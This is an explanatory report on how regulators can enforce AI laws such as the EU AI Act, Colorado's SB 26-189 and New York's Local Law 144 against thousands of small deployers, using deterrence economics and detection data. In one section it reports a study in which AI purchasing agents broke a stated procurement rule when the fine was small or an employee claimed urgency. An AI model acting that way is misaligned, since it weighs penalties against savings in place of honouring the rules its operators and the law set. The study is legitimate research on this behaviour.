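# Enforcing AI law on thousands of small deployers

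## Who the small deployers are and what AI laws ask of them

Enforcement is everything public authorities do to get people and organisations to follow a law, such as looking for violations, inspecting, advising, warning and fining. The European Union, South Korea and several American states now have statutes on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Public debate about these statutes mostly concerns the few companies that build the leading models, but many of the statutes also bind organisations that only use AI, for instance to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most of these organisations are small, and regulators do not know who they are.

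### Developers, deployers and the long tail

A small deployer might be a recruitment agency with 20 staff that subscribes to a tool for scoring and ranking job applications. A consultant then looks at the top ten. The company that makes and sells the tool is its developer, which EU law calls a provider, and the agency is a deployer. *Article 3*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.

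The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer more narrowly, as anyone doing business in the state who uses automated decision-making technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". Such decisions concern access to, or the terms of, education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes spell-checkers, spam filters and tools that only summarise documents for a human reader. It covers tools that rank or score applicants if the ranking affects who advances.

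The agency's position becomes less clear if it cancels the subscription and pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot instead. It would still be a deployer in Colorado, which exempts chatbots only while nobody intends them for consequential decisions. But the chatbot's developer has to provide documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured or contracted for, so the agency would have to explain its decisions to applicants without that documentation. In the EU, the same switch could make the agency the chatbot's provider, with much heavier duties, because Article 25 of the AI Act assigns that role to a firm that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

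The best American figures on how many firms use AI come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses said they used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Use grew over those months among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026 and shows a similar pattern, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Older Census figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services.

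Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Among the rest, 19.95% used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025). *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (Inzonex, 2026) cites Eurostat's 2024 figures by size, which show that 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small firms used AI. Small firms are those with 10 to 49 employees, a group that includes the agency. Newer national data suggest that more small firms have since adopted AI. In Ireland, where the overall rate in 2025 was 20.2%, close to the EU average, the national statistics office (CSO) found that 57.7% of large firms, 28.6% of medium-sized firms and 17.2% of small firms used AI.

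Large firms are more likely to use AI, but small firms are so numerous that they still make up most users. Roughly nine in ten American firms with paid staff have fewer than 20 employees. Suppose that 18% of these small firms use AI and that 37% of all the others do, which overstates use among the others because 37% is the rate for the largest size class. There would still be more than four small users for every larger one. These small users form the long tail, a very large number of deployers that each matter little alone but together account for much of AI use.

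The share of firms that use AI differs from the share of people who work in such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The count of firms matters more to an inspector, because 50 agencies require 50 separate visits, however few people work in each. Most firms that use AI do nothing that the stricter rules cover. The same paper found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. A shop that drafts advertisements with a chatbot has few duties under any of the laws below. None of these surveys counts the small firms that use AI to make decisions about people, which is the number a regulator would most want.

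### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" uses. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists many of these uses, including systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". The agency's tool fits that description. In a similar example published by the European Commission, caseworkers at an agency rely on a system that ranks candidates for vacancies. The Commission treats the system as high-risk and allows no exception, because the ranking directly affects whom the agency refers to employers. A consultant makes the final choice at the agency, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement alone does not change a tool's classification.

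According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must follow the developer's instructions for using the tool and have a competent, trained person with real authority oversee it. Any input data the agency controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The agency must monitor the tool's performance and, if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Only public bodies have to register as users, so these duties would bring a private agency to a regulator's notice only if it reported a risk.

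These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, including some that would supervise the agency.

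The amendments also exempt the developer and deployers of a high-risk system from the Act if the system reached the market before the new date, until its design changes significantly. The sale of a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. On that wording, an agency that signs up in 2028 for an unaltered tool from 2026 would have none of the Article 26 duties. It would acquire them on the day the developer made a significant change, which might reach the agency as an automatic update. An inspector would have to establish the software's design history before knowing whether the agency had broken any rule.

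Some lighter duties already apply. From February 2025, every deployer had to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Union softened this duty in July 2026, and deployers must now take measures to support literacy. The transparency rules of Article 50, including the requirement that deployers label deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

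Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Chapter XII*, caps the fine for breaking the deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, so if the agency turns over €2 million a year, it could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities must consider a small firm's economic viability, and they may choose a warning instead of a fine. They are the agency's only supervisors under the Act, because the Commission's AI Office handles the general-purpose models, certain systems built on them, and deployers that belong to the same corporate group as the developer.

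### What Colorado requires, and whether it exempts small firms

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new act, SB 26-189, drops most of the old one's risk-management requirements and focuses on what deployers must tell people. The agency must give applicants clear notice of its tool before the tool influences a decision, and a prominent notice or link where they apply is enough. If the decision goes against an applicant, the agency has 30 days to send a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it. The agency must also explain how to get further details, including the tool's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data behind the decision. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the case. That reviewer must be trained, have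 the authority to overrule the tool, and look at the underlying evidence. The agency must keep compliance records for three years.

This duty is lighter than running a risk-management programme, but the work grows with the number of applicants, not the size of the firm. If 200 people apply for a warehouse job and the consultant reads only the top ten applications, the agency probably owes the other 190 people an explanation.

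Colorado's new AI law does not exempt small deployers, though commentators have disagreed about this. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of a deployer has no staff or revenue threshold, and no later section adds one. The National Law Review also reads the new law as dropping the small-business exemption. The confusion probably stems from the 2024 act, which exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties. The new law's exemptions depend on sector. They cover much of what insurers, health-care bodies and makers of medical devices do, and they let lenders rely on notices that federal law already requires. Small firms may still get some relief because deployers have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a firm of 20 could argue that this requires less of it than of a bank. The attorney general's rules, due by 1 January 2027,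 may settle how much the duty depends on a firm's size.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a rejected applicant cannot sue under the act. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the firm notice and 60 days to fix the violation, unless it cannot be fixed or the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Such a "cure period" changes a firm's incentives even before it receives a notice.

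The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 to carry all this out in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or one person working two days a week to cover every deployer and developer in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, halfway through that budget year, so enforcement may eventually get more, but the sum shows the scale legislators had in mind. When the governor signed the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date.

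### Other laws with deployer duties

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) consists mostly of prohibitions, such as a ban on using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The agency would not break that ban merely by using a tool that happened to disadvantage one group. Illinois House Bill 3773 (2024), which amended the state's Human Rights Act, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and makes them liable if the AI has a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) requires notice and, for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, risk management and human oversight. These duties fall on businesses that build AI or offer products and services based on it, so an agency that only uses a bought tool in-house may count as a mere user and escape most of them.

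New York City has had its own law on automated hiring tools since 2023. Laws on frontier developers, such as California's, put no duties on firms like the agency.

| Law | Main duties on deployers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Small firms | Cure period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For high-risk uses: follow instructions, assign human oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform the people affected | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | No exemption, but the lower of the two figures is the cap | None fixed; warnings possible | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring |
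| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome; data correction and human review on request; records for three years | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | No exemption | 60 days, until 2030 | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | No use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm or crime | Attorney general | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per incurable one | No exemption | 60 days | 1 January 2026 |
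| Illinois House Bill 3773 | Notice of AI use in employment decisions; no discriminatory effect | Department of Human Rights; individuals can also bring claims | Damages and other relief; no fine specific to AI | Covers employers with a single employee | None | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Notice of generative or high-impact AI; risk management and human oversight for high-impact uses | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 | No exemption; state support | None fixed; no fines for at least the first year | 22 January 2026 |

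The laws' requirements vary considerably, but none of the laws fully exempts a 20-person firm. Where they make allowance for size, they mainly lower the penalty or allow time to correct violations, and they rarely remove the duty.

### Two ideas of why firms obey

One account of compliance is based on deterrence. In its standard form, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a firm compares what it saves by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. The expected loss depends on the sanction and on the detection probability, the chance that an authority finds the violation and acts on it. On this account, the agency will write to its 190 rejected applicants if staying silent would cost it more on average than writing, and a regulator can adjust two things, the size of the fine and the frequency of inspection. An inspection can influence the firm that receives it (specific deterrence)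 and others that hear about it (general deterrence). A regulator with a handful of staff and thousands of deployers to oversee would have to rely mostly on general deterrence.

The other account starts from the observation that many violations are not calculated. The agency's owner may never have heard of Annex III, or may assume that the software company has taken care of the law. A larger fine does not deter a firm that does not know the rule exists. This reasoning leads to cooperative compliance, in which the authority first advises, explains and allows time to correct, and sanctions only firms that refuse. But if the first visit brings only advice, a firm that knows the rule can safely ignore it until then. Most regulators mix the two styles, and the dispute is over how much of each to use and in what order.

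### Why the evidence comes from factories and smokestacks

AI law is too new to show which mixture works. The main EU and Colorado duties have not started, and the others in the table have been in force for less than a year. The best evidence therefore comes from environmental protection and workplace safety, where regulators have long had the same problem of very many sites, most of them small, and far too few inspectors to visit them regularly. Both US federal agencies in these fields date from the early 1970s and have kept records, so researchers have decades of data on which sites were inspected, what inspectors found, and how injuries or emissions changed afterwards. Some programmes chose sites partly at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it.

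The comparison has limits, which affect how much the later evidence can show. A saw guard stays in place until somebody removes it, but the agency's tool may change every few weeks without any action by the agency, so passing an inspection in March is weak evidence that the tool would pass in June. For this reason, Colorado's act mentions version numbers and change logs among the records a deployer may keep.

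Harm is also harder to see. An injured worker knows about the injury, and a monitor can measure what leaves a chimney. But an applicant whom the tool ranks 140th learns only that someone else got the job. A bias against older applicants, for example, would show up only in a comparison across hundreds of cases, which no single applicant can make. The notices that Colorado and the EU require should help a little, but firms that ignore the law mostly won't send them.

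Finally, there is often little to inspect on site. An inspector at the agency's office would find desks and a login page, while the model and perhaps the logs sit on the developer's servers. This could make inspection cheaper than in a factory, since a regulator can request records from any number of firms without travelling. But the regulator has to know which firms to contact. Unlike a factory, an agency that scores its applicants by machine is hard to identify from outside, because it looks the same as one whose staff read every application.

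## How the size of a fine and the chance of detection combine

Gary Becker's account of deterrence reduces to a short formula. Write c for the compliance cost, p for the detection probability and F for the fine. A firm that cares only about money complies when

c ≤ p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, the amount the firm would lose on average by breaking the rule. Suppose the 20-person recruitment agency would spend €6,000 a year complying with the EU AI Act, mostly on staff time for oversight and record-keeping. If the fine is €60,000, complying is cheaper only if the agency has more than a 10% chance of paying the fine each year. If the chance is 1%, the expected penalty is €600, and the agency saves an average of €5,400 a year by ignoring the law.

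An inspector who visits the agency and misses the violation adds nothing to p, and neither does a case that the authority cannot prove.

### The case for rare, very large fines

For a firm that weighs only its expected loss, what matters is the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the fine, F. A 10% chance of losing €60,000, a 1% chance of losing €600,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing €6 million all carry an expected loss of €6,000. The state, however, spends far less on inspections when it relies on a low chance of detection and a high fine. If an inspection costs €2,000 and a country has 10,000 deployers, inspecting a tenth of them each year costs €2 million, while inspecting one in a thousand costs €20,000. Raising the fine in the statute costs almost nothing, and when a firm pays it, the money only moves from the firm to the treasury.

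In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue that the best fine is the largest possible one, which in their model is everything the offender owns. If the fine were any lower, the state could raise it, inspect less and save money without weakening deterrence. The best detection probability is then low enough that some harmful violations go undeterred, because preventing the last few would cost more than it gained.

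Few economists offer this as practical advice, and much of Polinsky and Shavell's survey covers the conditions under which it fails. Several of those conditions fit small deployers fairly well.

### Why large fines fail for small firms

The most basic obstacle is that a firm cannot pay more than it has. At a 1% chance of detection, deterring the agency would take a fine of €600,000. Suppose the agency has €150,000 in cash, equipment and unpaid invoices. Any larger fine then has the same effect as a fine of €150,000. The company closes, and the owner, whom limited liability usually protects, can start another. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Even a fine that took everything the agency had would need a 4% chance of detection to deter it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state can add a prison sentence once a fine has exhausted the offender's wealth, but the AI laws described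 above threaten deployers only with financial loss.

Ruinous fines can also lower p. Juries may convict less readily when the sanction is severe, and offenders may try harder to hide. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) points out that a higher fine could therefore reduce the expected penalty. EU authorities, which must consider a small firm's viability, may be just as reluctant to ruin one. If an authority limited the agency's fine to €10,000, the chance of detection would need to be 60% to deter it.

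That €10,000 is half a percent of the agency's turnover. Corporate Crime Reporter's interview about American nursing homes, *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, gives the same proportion as the level below which fines may be too small to deter. It also mentions some evidence that very large fines damage the homes' finances, and leaves the right size open.

Maximum fines for minor breaches create another problem. If every breach cost the agency all it owned, an agency that had already failed to notify applicants would risk nothing more by ignoring signs that its tool marked down older people. One inspection would probably uncover both violations, so p is about the same for each, and only a difference in fines can give the agency a reason to avoid the worse one. Polinsky and Shavell call this marginal deterrence. It implies that fines should rise with harm and reach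 the maximum only for the worst conduct. The AI Act sets higher maximums for more serious breaches, as the law firm Orrick explains in *The EU AI Act* (2024). The agency could be fined up to 1% of turnover (€20,000) for giving an authority misleading information, 3% (€60,000) for breaking most duties, and 7% (€140,000) for using AI in a prohibited way.

An authority weakens deterrence when it wrongly clears violators, which lowers the expected penalty for breaking the rule, and when it wrongly fines compliant firms, which lowers the benefit of obeying it. Polinsky and Shavell's formula reduces the deterrent effect of the expected penalty by the sum of the two error rates. If inspectors clear 20% of the violators they examine and penalise 10% of the compliant firms, that effect falls by 30%, and the agency's threshold rises from 10% to about 14%. Such errors seem more likely when inspectors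 assess whether a ranking tool is biased than when they check for a missing saw guard.

Each fine also costs money to impose. Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 paper describes a polluter who does $10,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of escaping detection, where imposing the fine costs the state $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000. If imposing fines becomes expensive enough, the best policy in their model is not to enforce at all. This is a concern for case-by-case enforcement against small deployers, because a contested case against a firm of 20 people may need nearly as much legal work as one against a firm of 2,000.

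The owner of a small firm, however, often has most of their wealth in it and may fear a large loss more than its average cost would justify. Polinsky and Shavell show that such risk-averse people are easier to deter, and that the best fine for them is generally below the maximum. At these sums, the effect is modest. An owner with €150,000 and the logarithmic preferences that economists often assume would pay about €760 to escape a 1% chance of a €60,000 fine. An owner indifferent to risk would pay €600, and neither would spend €6,000.

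### A small and a large deployer under the EU cap

The table compares the agency with a recruiter who works alone and a very large employer that screens its own applicants. For all three, the AI Act's cap on fines for breaking deployer duties works out at 3% of turnover, which is less than €15 million for the two small firms and more for the large employer. The compliance costs are assumptions. The large employer's compliance cost is over 300 times the agency's, but its turnover is 5,000 times as large.

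| | Lone recruiter | 20-person agency | Large employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €200,000 | €2 million | €10 billion |
| Maximum fine | €6,000 | €60,000 | €300 million |
| Compliance cost per year | €6,000 | €6,000 | €2 million |
| Detection probability needed at the maximum fine | 100% | 10% | 0.67% |
| Expected penalty at 1% detection | €60 | €600 | €3 million |
| Fine needed at 1% detection | €600,000 | €600,000 | €200 million |

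If an authority inspects 1% of deployers each year and never misses a violation, the large employer complies and the other two do not. By not complying, the agency would save ten times its expected fine, and the lone recruiter a hundred times. Because the maximum fine is the same share of turnover for all three, the inspection rate at which compliance becomes cheaper depends only on its cost as a share of turnover. If compliance costs more than 3% of turnover, it costs more than the maximum fine, so no inspection rate makes it the cheaper choice.

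The large employer's compliance is less secure than it appears in the table. It depends on fines close to the maximum, since at 1% detection any fine below €200 million leaves violation profitable. It also depends on inspectors finding the violation on every visit. If they found it on only one visit in three, the expected penalty would fall to €1 million, half of what the firm saves. A company of that size would probably attract far more scrutiny than the 1% rate implies, so its real p is likely to be higher, but the agency is not prominent enough to draw that attention.

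Since the July 2026 amendments, the rule that caps small firms' fines at the lower figure has also covered small mid-caps, the next size class up, as the compliance website Lawwwing notes. For a company with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking deployer duties fell from €15 million to €3 million, so the probability of detection needed to deter it rose fivefold.

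Colorado's law has no percentage cap. It allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so 190 missing explanations could cost the agency up to $3.8 million if a court counted each one separately. That is many times what the agency owns, so its assets again limit what it can pay. While Colorado's cure period lasts, F is zero for most firms that correct a violation in time, however high p is.

### Violations that last for years

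The authority has more chances to find a violation that continues for years. If the chance of detection is 1% each year, the probability of at least one detection after n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% after five years and 9.6% after ten. Whether this changes the agency's decision depends on the kind of cost it is avoiding.

If the €6,000 is a one-off expense, such as setting up a system for notices and logs, the expected fine exceeds it in the eleventh year, after reaching about €2,900 over five years and €5,700 over ten. Few owners plan that far ahead, and a tool bought today is unlikely to last that long. If the €6,000 recurs every year, as staff time for oversight does, the savings grow too. After ten undetected years, the agency has saved €60,000, against an expected fine of €5,700. Under the AI Act, authorities must consider how long a violation lasted, but the maximum fine stays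 at 3% of one year's turnover unless they can treat each year as a separate infringement.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), calculates how likely repeated audits are to catch a defect. If an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a defect in a checked control 80% of the time, the chance of catching any particular defect is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. These figures assume an audit every year, which Indian law requires only of the most significant data processors. If a firm instead has a 1% chance of being audited in any year, the chance of catching the same defect is 0.32% a year and just under 1% over three years.

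### Detection capacity in India's data protection law

The same textbook applies a version of Becker's formula to India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which the country is phasing in. An organisation that holds personal data can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance, or save the money and risk a penalty. The penalty is 2,500 million rupees, the statutory maximum for failing to protect data, and Darapaneni and colleagues add a reputational loss of 1,000 million. They use a 15% probability that a data breach happens and that the authorities then detect and punish the failure.

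Breaking the law then costs an average of 525 million rupees, more than five times the cost of compliance. The organisation would comply if the chance of detection were anything above 2.9%. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the fines are already large enough and that compliance is limited by the capacity of India's Data Protection Board to detect violations. If the Board lacked resources, organisations would still break even a well-drafted law.

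The result is different for a small firm with total assets of 5 million rupees that would have to spend 1 million a year on compliance. The statutory maximum fine is 500 times its assets, but the owner can lose no more than 5 million from the fine and the reputational loss together. Complying therefore saves money only if the chance of detection is above 20%. At the textbook's 15%, the expected loss is 750,000 rupees, so the firm does not comply. This happens because compliance costs shrink less than assets do as firms get smaller. Darapaneni and colleagues read the research on European data protection law as showing that uniform duties weigh most heavily on small firms.

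The conclusion about detection therefore applies more strongly to small firms, because raising the maximum fine doesn't increase what the firm can lose. The required probability of detection is also much harder to reach. In the Indian model, a data breach helps expose the violation because customers complain and journalists write about it. When an agency fails to tell applicants about its ranking tool, no comparable event exposes the violation.

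### Whether managers respond to certainty or severity

Research on real firms does not strongly support two assumptions behind all these calculations. The first is that managers have a rough idea of p and F, compare them with c, and act on the answer. The second is that the fine and the chance of detection are interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect.

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) is the most relevant study for small deployers. It covers 410 Australian nursing homes with about 40 staff on average. Braithwaite and Makkai chose this setting partly because the model ought to work there. In a large company, top managers may not know that a department is breaking the law, but the director of nursing in a small home controls nearly everything.

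A government team had just inspected each home against 31 new standards of care and given it a score out of 31. The inspections took six and a half hours on average. Braithwaite and Makkai then asked the directors how likely the authorities were to discover six continuing breaches, how likely each possible sanction was to follow, and how much each sanction would hurt. They used the answers to calculate the expected penalty as each director saw it and compared it with the home's compliance.

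They found almost no relationship between the total expected penalty and the official compliance score. The correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Only the perceived chance of detection by the state government correlated significantly with compliance, at 0.10; no sanction's perceived likelihood or severity did. That correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in compliance between homes, and the effect disappeared when they put all the sanctions into one model. The perceived chance of detection by the federal government, which ran the inspections, made no difference.

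Braithwaite and Makkai then tested whether the theory held only for owners, for profit-making homes, for directors who thought about sanctions, for unemotional directors, for those with little belief in the standards, or where compliance was cheap. None of these refinements worked. Many directors told the researchers that they had never thought much about sanctions, and some called their estimates wild guesses.

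This is strong evidence that small organisations do not closely adjust their compliance to the expected penalty, but weaker evidence about what happens when enforcement is nearly absent. On average, the directors put the chance of federal detection at 76%, which Braithwaite and Makkai considered unrealistically high. The agency's owner may well believe that nobody will ever check, so a study of people who mostly expect to be caught reveals little about how that owner would behave. The homes also depended on government money and had just been inspected. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up with repeated observations, again gave the theory partial support on detection. Chief executives who thought detection likely ran somewhat more compliant organisations.

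Two reviews that share some authors cover a wider range of offences, from pollution to price-fixing. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, sanctions and regulatory action. Punitive sanctions tended to go with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs, such as those without control variables, were most likely to report that an intervention worked, so the true effect may be smaller than the average estimate.

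Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest regular inspections with an educational or cooperative element and, above all, a combination of measures.

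The reviews do not fully agree. The earlier one, by Simpson and colleagues, found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, with mixed and insignificant results for companies. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, gives that review a "high" confidence rating and the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues a "low" one, which is a reason to treat the second review's more optimistic findings with care. Neither review supports relying on heavier punishment alone. If the owner does not know that the agency's maximum fine is €60,000, raising it to €120,000 would probably do little, and certainly less than the formula implies. More frequent inspection has somewhat better support, perhaps because a visit is hard to overlook.

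### AI agents that make the decision

Some firms now let AI agents choose suppliers and place orders, so software may be weighing the fine against the savings. For example, the agency might ask an agent to pick its next screening tool, and the compliant product might cost more. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve AI models behave in a similar position.

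Each model played a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. Its instructions mentioned a state rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost an extra $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the enforcement details, which ranged from no mention of a penalty, through an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, to a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. They ran each combination 25 times.

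When the rule was a plain command with no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a small fine made some of them comply less often. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely. Gemma 4, also from Google, fell from 100% to 48%. Five models complied every time even with the small fine. The small fine lowered compliance more when the instructions only mentioned that the rule existed, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 60% to 8%.

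Becker's formula correctly predicts violation when the fine is small, since an unlikely $2,400 fine cannot outweigh a certain $2,400 saving. But it cannot explain why the same models obeyed when nobody mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late. A regulator that advertises a low fine and a low inspection rate could have the same effect on a firm's software.

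News that a similar company had been fined raised compliance sharply, from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini, although the stated fine and audit odds were still low. This is an unusually pure case of general deterrence, though human managers seldom receive such news just as they are making a decision. The results come from a simulated office, and each percentage is based on at most 25 runs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. Other pressures could also outweigh the enforcement message. When an employee said that the order was urgent, and the instructions mentioned the rule and the small fine but did not specifically tell the model to obey the law, no model complied more than 9% of the time.

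## Finding small deployers and detecting violations

The detection probability, p, is the product of four chances. An authority has to know that a firm exists and uses AI, somebody has to look at how the firm uses it, that person has to recognise the violation, and the authority has to be able to prove it. If each chance were 30%, p would be 0.8%. To inspect even 1% of deployers, an authority needs a list of deployers to choose from.

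Neither the EU nor Colorado requires private deployers to register as deployers. Company registers show which firms are recruitment agencies, but not which of them use AI to rank applicants. Environmental agencies had an easier task when they compiled inventories of dry cleaners and printers, because the equipment those businesses use is easy to see. If one recruitment agency in 20 used a ranking tool and each visit cost €2,000, an inspector who chose agencies at random would spend an average of €40,000 to find one deployer, which might not have broken the law.

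### How violations come to light

Complaints cost little to collect, and they work best when the victim can see the violation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces several laws whose violations workers can see. In 2024 it received 436 complaints about paid sick leave (citymeetings.nyc, *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024*, 2025) and 206 about the city's law on work schedules (citymeetings.nyc, *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years*, 2025). Employees who lose a day's pay while ill know what happened and who did it, but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool ranked them. Small firms also attract few complaints because they deal with few people. If one applicant in 10,000 complained, a firm with 2,000 applicants a year would face about one complaint every five years.

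Registration gives an authority firms' names and addresses. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) licenses more than 45,000 businesses. DCWP (2026) announced that in one week of February 2026 it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered ones. Later, the city wrote to more than 56,000 employers about its time-off law, using lists of restaurants, licence holders and past enforcement targets. Neither campaign concerned AI law, but they show how quickly an authority can reach small firms once it has their addresses.

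A register of AI deployers would miss the firms that never sign up, including those that don't know they have to. Self-reporting has limits even inside government. New York's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI, 2026) publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, and the latest edition has a record number of entries. But the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Private firms have less reason than city agencies to volunteer this information.

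If a law makes firms publish a notice, anyone can look for it online. This exposes firms whose notices are inadequate, but a firm that publishes no notice may be breaking the law or may have no AI to declare.

Staff can reveal violations that outsiders cannot see, such as a consultant approving every ranking without reading the applications. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it generally requires internal reporting channels only in firms with 50 or more workers. In a firm of 20, the owner could probably guess who had reported a breach. Staff may also not know that the practice is illegal, especially if the owner does not know either.

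Remote testing means probing a firm from outside, for instance by sending fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's age. It needs no cooperation from the firm or from a victim, but it is hard to use on a small deployer because detecting a difference can take many applications. Suppose a tool advances 10% of younger applicants and 7% of equally qualified older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 1,350 independent applications from each group. A firm would notice 2,700 extra applications for a warehouse job that attracts 200 real applicants. Testers would also see only the outcome, so they could not tell whether the gap came from an AI tool or a prejudiced consultant.

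### New York City's Local Law 144

The best evidence on how these routes work for AI comes from New York City, which passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law was the first to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city.

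According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The employer must give candidates this notice at least ten business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

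The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can use a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the number, although other laws may make the employer liable for discrimination.

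Whether a tool falls under the law depends on how much weight the employer gives it. DCWP's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A recruitment agency whose consultant reads only the ten top-ranked applications seems to be covered, since the ranking alone eliminates everyone else. If the agency's owner describes the ranking as one factor among several, with no more weight than the others, the same software is not covered, and nobody checks that description unless DCWP opens a case.

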